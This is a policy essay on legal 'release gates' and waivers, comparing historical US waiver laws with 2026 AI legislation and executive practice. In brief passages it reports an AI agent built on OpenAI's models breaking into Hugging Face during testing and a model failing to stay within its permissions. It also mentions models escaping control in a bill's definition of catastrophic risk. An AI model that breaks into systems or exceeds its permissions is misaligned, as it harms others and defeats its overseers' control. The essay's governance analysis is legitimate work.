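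Some American reformers want to reverse the default in the National Emergencies Act for this reason. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that a new emergency lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and that each yearly renewal also require Congress's approval. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress after the midterms to start enacting limits.

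The War Powers Resolution is default-closed on paper, but it did not stop the war in Iran. PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported that Congress made no attempt to enforce the deadline. The president both commanded the forces and decided whether the deadline had passed, so he could continue the war if Congress did nothing. An AI release gate could separate those roles by having the evaluator issue the ministry a digital key that stops working on the day the waiver expires. To keep the model running, the government would have to obtain a new key or break the lock, and either would involve people who know the expiry date. The key might expire during an attack, which is a reason to base the expiry date on the length of the test and hold the renewal vote several days earlier.

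Drafters face the same choice when they give the evaluator a deadline, as some AI bills do. If a model may go into service after the deadline even without a report, a government that wants no tests can cut the evaluator's staff and wait. If the model must stay locked until the report arrives, the evaluator can ban it permanently by never finishing.

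## Gates whose waiver must be signed and published

A legislature can also let the head of government have the model on the day she asks for it, provided she signs a waiver and publishes it. Such a gate restrains her only through the support, office, allies or cooperation she would lose once people knew.

### The parts of a public waiver

In a full version of this design, a named senior official personally signs the waiver, gives written reasons, notifies the legislature, publishes the document, and then faces a consequence the law has set in advance, such as a confidence vote within two weeks. These requirements support the conditions that make a rule self-enforcing: others see the act, agree on what it was, expect one another to react, and find reacting worthwhile.

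Only the head of government may sign the waiver, so it is clear who was responsible, even for a release that happens in small steps. Her written reasons record what she claimed to know that day. If she wrote that the rival was eight weeks from deployment and it was actually three years away, she can't say later that she had a longer contest in mind.

If the legislature is notified of a waiver, no member can claim not to have heard about it. Publishing the waiver also lets each group know that the others know. A stated consequence, such as a scheduled confidence vote, makes it easier to react because nobody has to look disloyal by proposing the vote in the middle of a crisis.

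Publishing waivers also exposes breaches almost as clearly as banning waivers does, because an engineer who sees an untested model in use can check whether a waiver exists. This works only if the law never allows secret waivers.

### Experimental drugs for soldiers

An American law on experimental drugs, which grew out of the Gulf War of 1991, has four of the five parts. Representative Christopher Shays told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 1999 that, before the war, the armed forces had no approved exception to the rule that people must consent before taking an experimental drug. In December 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, let its commissioner waive consent for troops in combat. A report by the research organisation RAND, on the Pentagon's GulfLINK website, examines how he used the power for pyridostigmine bromide, a pill against nerve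 gas, and for a botulism vaccine.

Many veterans later reported illnesses that doctors could not explain, and in 1998 Congress gave the decision to the president alone. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president may waive consent for a military operation only after finding in writing that asking for it is not in the interests of national security. The defence secretary must request the waiver personally and send the president's finding to the senior members of both parties on the congressional defence committees.

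A 1999 executive order added more steps. The secretary must describe the threat and hand over the minutes and votes of the ethics board that reviewed the drug. The FDA commissioner certifies how strong the evidence for the drug is. The secretary then publishes a notice, and the waiver lapses after a year at most. To renew it, the secretary must submit an updated request that identifies any new information. No stated consequence follows automatically when the president signs the waiver.

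No president is publicly known to have signed one of these waivers, although the United States has since fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A secret waiver is conceivable, but leading members of both parties would have had to keep quiet about it. By contrast, the commissioner had used his power for two products within weeks of getting it. This would be strong evidence that requiring a president's signature deters waivers, but what the Pentagon did instead weakens it.

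In 1998 the Pentagon began vaccinating troops against anthrax without asking for their consent. The vaccine had a licence from 1970, which the Pentagon took to cover inhaled anthrax, the form troops would face in an attack. An expert panel had reported in 1985 that there was too little evidence to judge the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. CIDRAP News' *FDA issues emergency order on military anthrax shots* reports that about 1.25 million military personnel had received the shots by early 2005. By then the military had also disciplined or forced out some of those who refused.

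Six service members and civilian workers sued. Judge Emmet Sullivan, in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), found that the vaccine was investigational for this use and that the Pentagon was violating the consent law. He pointed out that if the need was urgent, a presidential waiver would be "an expeditious end to this controversy".

President Bush did not sign a waiver. Two weeks after the ruling, the FDA published a final order approving the vaccine against anthrax however it entered the body, completing a review unfinished since 1985. In October 2004 Sullivan stopped the programme again and sent the order back to the FDA because the public had not had a proper chance to comment.

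The FDA then turned to a new power to authorise unapproved uses of medicines in emergencies, which it used for the first time in January 2005. The agency's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Anthrax Vaccine Adsorbed* (2005) records that the deputy defence secretary had found "a significant potential for a military emergency". The authorisation looks like a bypass, because it meant the Pentagon could use the vaccine again, and once more no president had signed a waiver.

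The Pentagon had avoided needing the president's signature, but it was still bound by the rule that the signature would have lifted. The FDA let the shots resume on condition that troops could refuse them without punishment. Sullivan accepted those terms in April, as CIDRAP News reported, and a later article by the Air Education and Training Command put acceptance among eligible personnel at 50 per cent. The consent law forbids giving soldiers an unapproved drug against their will, and nobody did so while the authorisation lasted. Bush could have removed the option to refuse by signing a similar waiver for emergency products, but he did not sign that either.

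The military faced the same choice with the Covid-19 vaccine. In July 2021 the Justice Department's *Requiring the Use of a Vaccine Subject to an Emergency Use Authorization* advised the Pentagon to obtain a presidential waiver before ordering troops to take a vaccine that had only emergency authorisation. According to the Department of Defense, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin told the forces the next month that he would seek the president's approval by mid-September, or as soon as the FDA granted a full licence. The licence for Pfizer's vaccine came first, and Austin's order covered only licensed vaccines.

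People discharged by the Coast Guard later argued that it had broken the law anyway, because licensed doses were not available. In their case, *Harkins v. United States* (2025), Judge Bonilla describes a petty officer who asked at two military bases and at local pharmacies and found only the emergency-authorised version. The government replied that the two versions were medically interchangeable.

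Twice, an administration relied on an FDA decision instead of a presidential waiver. In the anthrax case, the most likely reason is that a president who signed a waiver would have been held responsible for every illness that soldiers later blamed on the vaccine. The 2021 case is weaker evidence, since Austin had said publicly that he would ask for a waiver and may not have needed one. In both cases the rule did bind for months, and the shots stayed voluntary during that time. The rule failed between 1998 and 2003, when the Pentagon denied that it applied, and there were no waivers in those years either.

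### Weapons that skip their tests

Since 1986 American law has barred most major weapons from full production until testers have fired realistic munitions at them and studied the damage. The defence secretary can waive the requirement to test a complete, combat-ready vehicle if he certifies to Congress, early in the programme, that doing so would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. He must also explain how he will find out whether the crew would survive. The F-22 fighter received such a waiver in the 1990s, and engineers fired at parts of the aircraft instead.

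These waivers don't deter much, and perhaps they shouldn't, because few people would want the navy to sink a new destroyer as a test. Their most useful feature is the alternative plan, which a release gate could copy by requiring the head of government to name a shorter test for the model to undergo before or during its early use.

A separate law covers operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. A major weapon cannot go beyond "low-rate" production until those tests are complete, and an independent testing director reports on them to Congress. But the law limits how many the Pentagon buys, not whether troops use them. The F-35 fighter entered service before its tests were complete, and nobody had to waive the law. The Pentagon approved it for full-rate production only in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly a thousand, and the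 Marines had declared their first squadron ready for combat more than eight years earlier.

The United States handled missile defence similarly, under more pressure. In December 2002 President Bush announced that the country would field its first interceptors against long-range missiles in 2004, with North Korea as the main worry. His administration's next budget proposal would have exempted the system from the operational-testing law. After senators objected, Congress allowed research money to pay for the first interceptors but did not enact the exemption.

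The Pentagon avoided the limit on production by treating the site in Alaska as a "test bed" that could also shoot down a real missile. In tests in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to leave their silos. Others of the same type were already installed in Alaska. Bush had made the decision to go ahead openly and had won re-election before these tests.

The Pentagon's testing director does the most to keep such cases visible, and since 2006 has also had to report to Congress when the Pentagon puts a major weapon into use before its tests are done. A government can weaken that office without changing the law, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did in May 2025 when he cut its staff roughly in half.

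### An embassy and 38 signatures

The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 required the United States to move its embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem by the end of May 1999. If the embassy did not move by then, the State Department would lose half of its money for buildings abroad in the following year. The president could suspend this penalty for six months at a time by reporting to Congress that the suspension was necessary to protect national security interests.

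Bill Clinton signed the first waiver in June 1999. He and his three successors then signed one every six months, for a total of 38 by December 2017. The embassy opened in Jerusalem in May 2018, under a president who wanted it there.

Almost everything about the Jerusalem Embassy Act's waiver was public. The Senate had passed the Act by 93 votes to 5, the president signed the waiver in his own name, and the text appeared in the government's official journal. But signing had few consequences for him. The Act set a penalty for missing the deadline to move the embassy, but none for signing the waiver. It didn't require him to explain what had changed since the last one, so each president could reissue much the same paragraph. Signing was also the cautious choice, because it left the embassy where it was, while moving it risked unrest and a quarrel with Arab governments. Under an AI release gate,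 the cautious choice is to wait, and signing a waiver would change the status quo by allowing the release.

The signatures may still have had some effect. Supporters of the embassy move knew when each waiver was due and could complain in advance. Donald Trump had promised the move as a candidate and disappointed them by signing a waiver in June 2017. In December, in the week the next waiver was due, he recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital and ordered the move. The deadline may have brought that decision forward, but he might have made it anyway.

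### Why some waivers become routine

| | Troops' consent | Live-fire tests | Jerusalem embassy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | President | Defence secretary | President |
| Known waivers | None since 1998 | Several | 38 by December 2017 |
| Who may lose by it | Soldiers who get the drug | Crews, years later | Voters who wanted the move |
| Who is watching | Soldiers, veterans and their lawyers | Testing director and defence committees | Campaigners, twice a year |
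| What each waiver needs | An account of the threat and the drug | A plan for other tests | A finding that the last one also made |

Three records are too few to show which of these differences matters most, but the first column suggests why a president might hesitate. A soldier knows he is being injected, and he can sue. People whom a faulty AI model might harm usually don't know they are at risk until the harm happens. The crews who have to rely on the model are the nearest equivalent to the soldiers, so drafters could require the ministry to tell every unit that its model has not finished testing. Companies that waited for approval of their own models would also have a grievance and the lawyers to pursue it.

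Public attention fades as waivers are repeated, so the first waiver of a release gate would lead the news but the sixth might not. If each untested release has a 10 per cent chance of doing visible harm, the chance that the first five all pass without visible harm is 59 per cent. The public will therefore more likely than not come to think that waivers are safe, although the risk of the next one is unchanged.

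Requiring fresh reasons helps only if someone other than the signer supplies some of them. A head of government can copy last year's paragraph about the rival more easily than an evaluator's account of what the tests have found so far and what remains unknown. The order on troops' consent requires a certificate from the FDA commissioner describing the evidence on the particular drug, but the Jerusalem Act had no similar requirement.

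### When the waiver is secret

In the two-month case, the case for a waiver rests on an intelligence report. Publishing the report could show the rival how the officers found out, and publishing the waiver alone would reveal that the army has a new model. The head of government will therefore want to classify both. Even the order on troops' consent requires public notice only as far as is "consistent with classification requirements".

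One partial answer is to tell a few legislators, so that somebody outside the executive knows but the rival does not. American presidents must approve each covert action in a signed, written finding and report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee.

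But the eight can't tell the people who would have to act with them. In July 2003, after a briefing to a similarly small group on Bush's secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice-President Dick Cheney. He explained that he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He put a copy in a safe, and the public first learned of the letter more than two years later, after *The New York Times* had revealed the programme. A legislator in his position knows of the waiver but cannot count on anyone else to react, and once the secret is out, the government can say that he knew all along.

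A president may also skip the notice. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran, directing the Central Intelligence Agency not to inform Congress, which learned of the sales that November after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Reagan's approval fell from 67 to 46 per cent within a month in a *New York Times*/CBS poll, though much of that drop probably reflected anger at selling arms to Iran rather than at the missing notice. A gate's drafters could strengthen the small group by letting any three of its members call the whole legislature into closed session. That would make leaks more likely, since several hundred people would know the secret instead of eight.

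Delayed publication keeps the secret while it is most valuable and lets everyone react later. By then it is too late to stop the release, and the deterrent is much weaker. Suppose immediate publication would carry an expected punishment of 30 points, just enough to stop a leader who would gain 30 from the release. If the waiver is published after a year, and she has a 70 per cent chance of still being in office, the expected punishment is 21 points. After five years, with a 20 per cent chance, it is 6.

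Governments also postpone publication dates. In 1992 Congress ordered that all records on President Kennedy's assassination be released within 25 years, unless the president certified that disclosure would cause identifiable harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both used that exception, and some of the records stayed secret until 2025.

A gate's waiver could be published after a much shorter delay than in either example. The head of government is mainly hiding a two-month head start, so most of the reason for secrecy ends when the rival fields its own model or the evaluators finish. The law could require publication when the first of these happens and let her black out only how the intelligence officers got their information. She would still be in office then, and the ministry might still be using the model.

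The third possibility is to publish the fact of the waiver and keep the reasons secret. Workers at the air base known as Area 51 sued in the 1990s, alleging that the air force burned toxic waste there in open pits. American law lets the president exempt a federal site from the hazardous-waste rules for a year at a time in the country's "paramount interest". In 1995 President Clinton published a short order that exempted the base from any duty under those rules to disclose secret information. He and his successors renewed it year after year.

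Anyone could see that an exemption existed and who had signed it. With that information, the engineer in the ministry could tell a waiver from a breach and would know whether to speak out. But readers could not judge whether the exemption was justified, and the renewals attracted little notice because there were no new facts to discuss. The order also named a site that the government barely acknowledged. A government worried about such disclosure could publish only a count, such as two waivers in the last quarter. Legislators could then ask questions, but an engineer could not tell whether either waiver covered the model in front of her.

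### When the public is grateful

Even when the waiver is published in full, a frightened public may reward the leader who signs it. Survey respondents tend to forgive a leader whose policy they like, and voters who believe that the rival is eight weeks away may strongly favor a waiver. Suppose the waiver loses the head of government 10 points with her coalition partners but gains her 15 with voters. Publishing it then leaves her 5 points better off than releasing the model secretly. She might sign it on television, and she might sign even when the evidence of a threat is weak, because the announcement itself gains her support.

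Voters who are grateful for a waiver at first may later hold it against the politician who signed it. In October 2002, when war with Iraq was popular, 77 of the 100 American senators voted to authorise it. Hillary Clinton was one of them, and Barack Obama repeatedly used the vote against her in the 2008 Democratic primaries. But a leader who doubts that the state will survive the year has little reason to think about the election after next.

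A legislature can make the consequence of signing a waiver depend less on the political mood at the time by having the evaluators continue testing after the waiver and holding the confidence vote only after they report. Suppose the leader who signs would lose her coalition, worth 50 points to her, if the report found a severe fault, and would lose nothing otherwise. She gains 30 points from early release, so she signs if she thinks the chance of a severe fault is below 60 per cent and waits if she thinks it is higher. The more likely she thinks a severe fault is when she signs, the greater the risk of punishment she faces, however popular the release is.

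This kind of gate requires evaluators whom the official signing the waiver cannot dismiss or deprive of staff, and a model the ministry can still switch off. Legislators would also have to care about the evaluators' report, and they might not. Congress kept paying for more missile interceptors after they had twice failed to leave their silos.

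## The AI release gates of 2026 measured against the three designs

In the summer of 2026 the American government held back models from two companies, although Congress had passed no law on when it should do so. Several bills would now set rules, but the most detailed would make officials sign and publish their reasons mainly when they stop a release, whereas a leader in a rivalry for survival is tempted to allow a release too early.

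### Holding models back without a law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers. MeriTalk reports that a developer may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a passage disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

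Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, restricting access by foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply, so it shut off access for everyone, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready two weeks after that. It had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reported that the public would get the model on 9 July, 13 days later than OpenAI had planned.

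By the strict test, the request bound OpenAI for those 13 days. Whether the company could have refused is less clear, because it had just watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of what Trump does, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. No rule bound the government in either case, and it chose when to hold a model back and when to allow its release.

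In late July Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described open questions about how the review would work and which models it would cover. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked who even had access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent.)

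### Why nobody could see a breach

If the rule is secret and officials decide each case as they like, outsiders have no way to identify a breach.

Suppose the framework calls for 30 days of testing, and the White House approves a model after eight because the army wants it. That could be a permitted waiver, a violation, or the normal procedure for a model that looked harmless. An engineer may know when testing began and when the army started using the model, but she has no published requirement to compare the dates with. Because the president would hold the document, legislators who wanted to punish the president would first have to argue about what the rule was.

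The framework may contain nothing a president could break. Executive orders usually end with a clause that prevents anyone from suing the government for ignoring them, and a president can revoke one at any time. If officials also have full discretion under the framework, every decision they make complies with it. The chance of punishment for a breach, p in the formula p × S ≥ G, is then close to zero, however angry people might be if they knew what had happened. Voters may still punish a president if the model does visible harm, but they could do that without a gate.

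The June closures became public because Anthropic's customers lost a product and OpenAI's had to wait for one, so both companies had to explain why. An early release disappoints no customers. If the government had allowed GPT-5.6 to be released 13 days before its own testers were satisfied, probably only the testers and a few officials would have known.

The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical example, the administration secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, while refusing the Democrats. Without published criteria, a refused party could not easily show that it qualified.

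Discretion has some merit. When Anthropic announced in April how good Mythos was at hacking, officials faced a new kind of danger, and a detailed rule written the year before might have been useless. Some of the tests also have to stay secret. Neither reason requires the government to hide how long the review lasts, who decides, or whether a given model has finished it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a fixed procedure on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. Models would not have to pass a government test before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop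 one in an emergency.

To do so, he must identify an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a real danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escape control.

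The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment and lasts at most 45 days. To hold the model longer, he must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and his main reasons. A final order lapses after 90 days, and he can renew it only by making a new finding based on the current facts. He must publish final orders and renewals, but may redact passages for national security. He must also send Congress a copy of every order within three days. The developer can demand a hearing on a provisional order and challenge a final one in a federal court in Washington.

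Allowing the model's release is much easier. If the Secretary does nothing, the order lapses. He then has seven days to notify four congressional committees but need not publish anything. If he lifts an order early, he must publish a written determination, so an official who wanted to avoid attention would let it lapse.

The longer the Secretary held a model, the more findings he would have to publish. Holding a dangerous model for a year would require a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and he would have to defend four published findings. He could release the same model after 45 days without publishing anything. A two-month hold would require one published finding, to cover the last 15 days.

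One clause makes this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal officer, including the President, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge them in court. This is a serious attempt to bind a state by statute, and the events of June show why Congress might want it. But the clause covers only restrictions that rest substantially on catastrophic risk, so a president could avoid it by saying that he was keeping technology from a foreign rival. The larger problem in a rivalry is that the clause binds a president who wants to stop a release, while the head of government in the two-month case wants to hurry one.

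The bill does even less about the government's own use. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the army lawfully used an untested model to run part of its command system, the Secretary could not cite the danger from that use as grounds for an order. The Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, could still suspend the model because of a danger it posed elsewhere. But the bill lets him limit an order to particular users or purposes, so he could cut off the public and leave the army connected.

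It is reasonable to make officials justify holding a model back, because an order can cost a company billions of dollars and a government can use one to punish a critic. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, and doubts that anyone should trust the administration with this power. Punishing critics may be the more likely abuse in ordinary times, but in a rivalry for survival the greater danger is that an official lets an order lapse because the army is in a hurry. The drafters could guard against both by requiring a signed and published finding at every expiry, whether the Secretary renews the order or lets it end.

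Trahan has since revised the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the new version, as described in her 19 November summary, would keep state laws that protect people more strongly than the federal law does, whereas the July text would have overridden many of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December, and describes that version as the least prescriptive of three serious bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

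### Other bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, comes closer to a release gate. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, access to a powerful model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. But the bill permits deployment if the government does not finish in time, according to MeriTalk.

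That makes the gate default-open. Suppose the NSA has enough staff for four full reviews in 60 days, and developers submit seven models. Developers could release three of them unreviewed without anyone signing a waiver or breaking the law.

Gottheimer argues that private testing firms lack the security clearances and capacity to replace the government, and he may be right. But the NSA belongs to the department most likely to want a model early. In the two-month case, the head of government could ask the NSA's director to finish the review in a week, and it would look efficient.

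Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could block a model under the draft, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, having lost two products to export controls in June. A judge is at least harder for a president to remove than a cabinet secretary. But the government would again have to prove its case only to stop a release, not to allow one.

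Two proposals from early December would rely more heavily on controlling release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. It would therefore cover internal use, which a rule about outside deployment alone would miss. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. He would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

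The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closer to a gate with no waiver. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) explains that developers could not train advanced systems or deploy unreleased ones until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The gate would be closed by default, but a president would still have considerable influence over when it opened, because he would normally choose the department's leaders. A president who wanted models quickly could appoint officials who wrote lenient rules.

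Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act deals with models already in use. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill followed the disclosure that an agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the developer offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

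### When the government is the user

All of these bills are mainly about companies. A few other rules apply to a government's own use of AI, but the government can waive or change those more easily.

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 concerns the use of AI by the national-security agencies. The president who signed such a memorandum can amend it alone, whatever it requires of officials. Presidents keep some of these memoranda classified, so the public may not learn of a change.

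The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a release gate for weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, unless it falls into one of several exempt categories. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for "urgent military need", but cannot waive the separate legal review. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report such waivers to the defence committees every year.

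The directive requires a named signer, a stated ground for skipping the review and some notice to Congress. The ground can be read as broadly as "national survival", and a yearly report may arrive many months after the weapon went into service. The committees would still learn who had skipped the review, which is more than anyone outside the government can count on under the unpublished framework. The directive also doesn't cover most uses of a general model, because a model that drafts a battle plan or ranks possible targets for an officer to choose from is not an autonomous weapon.

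The directive is department policy, and the defence secretary can rewrite it. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their makers intend. He also set up a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. His reasoning is close to that of the head of government in the two-month case, and he applied it across the whole department before any particular alarm had been raised.

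A supplier can act as a release gate by refusing the government's terms, but only if the government cannot buy from another company. Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models on classified systems, and the administration moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". In February 2026, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

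The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about its limits. It does not apply to systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A European army could therefore use an untested model without obtaining a waiver, breaching the Act or hiding a bypass.

For civilian uses, the Act has one of the better waivers. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that helps assess asylum claims, a provider has to check that it meets the Act's requirements, in most cases by its own assessment. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system into use before this check is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the authority has to inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the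 permission was justified.

In an urgent case, the police can use the system first and ask for authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, they have to stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This resembles Gross's proposal to act and then ask for approval, except that here the law permits the act and a regulator judges it. These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often authorities use the exception.

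### Promises by companies

Companies' own policies offer a limited comparison, because a company that falls behind may lose customers or go bankrupt but does not risk invasion. If a company drops its own gate under that milder pressure, a state could be expected to do the same under greater pressure.

Anthropic weakened its gate in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its chief executive later applied the same condition to the United States and China. The company made the change openly, though customers and staff could have left in protest, so it evidently thought it could bear the consequences.

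By contrast, OpenAI in September shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This shows that a developer can hold back a finished product in the middle of a race. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety policy bound it, because the company had strong reasons of its own not to sell such a model after having to explain how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had other models to sell in the meantime.

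Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November their leaders separately called for tighter rules and cited their own recent pauses. A company that wants to pause has good reason to ask for a law, because a law would make its competitors pause too.

The White House has so far preferred an agreement. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. He called it "morally binding". It has no statutory basis, so agencies cannot fine companies for ignoring it and courts cannot order them to comply.

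CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said it would "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates give the accord a little strength, since a journalist can find out whether a company has an auditor. But they concern how companies supervise themselves, and none requires a model to pass a test before release. The White House's account of the meeting contains no promise about the government's own use of AI.

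### Which side bears the burden

The table lists the main gates but omits the December proposals. The first row describes what happens in practice, because the written policy states that there is no gate.

| Gate | Who can close it | Who can open it | If officials do nothing | What they publish | The government's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American practice since June 2026 | White House and Commerce Department | The same officials | Unclear; OpenAI waited for approval | No criteria or reasons | No known limit |
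| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, or expiry | Models go out; orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Final orders, renewals and early lifting, but not lapses | Lawful use left out |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its review | NSA, or a missed deadline | The model goes out after 30 or 60 days | No duty that MeriTalk reports | Duties fall on developers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The judge | Models go out | Court rulings, unless sealed | Duties fall on developers |
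| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials | The same officials, or the deputy secretary by waiver | The weapon waits | Yearly report to Congress | Autonomous weapons only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | The provider after its assessment, or an authority under Article 46 | The system waits | Exceptions go to the Commission and member states | Civilian use only |
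| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Models go out | Target dates | None |
| Company policies | The company | The company | The company decides | Mostly what it chooses | None |

None of these gates makes early release impossible for a state. Only the Pentagon's directive and the EU's Act hold a system back by default and also cover some official use. Both contain waivers, and neither covers an army's use of a general model for planning or intelligence.

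Several of the American proposals set time limits that work against caution. In Ackerman's scheme, the government loses its exception if nobody acts, but the FRONTIER Act treats the hold on release as the exception, so the hold ends when the time limit expires. A late review has the same effect under the American AI Security Act. Under either bill, the head of government could get an early release by waiting while her own officials let the deadline pass.

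The FRONTIER Act also publicizes the wrong decision for this purpose. The Commerce Secretary signs, explains and publishes when he keeps a model back. Under the law on experimental drugs for soldiers, a president has to sign to waive the protection, and no president is publicly known to have done so. If a Commerce Secretary is as reluctant to sign, the FRONTIER Act could make him hesitate to hold back a model even when the danger is real.

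A bill reversing this would need more support than the present ones. A president would have to sign a law limiting his own freedom to release a model, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and at 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House, who would be voting to bind a president of their own party.
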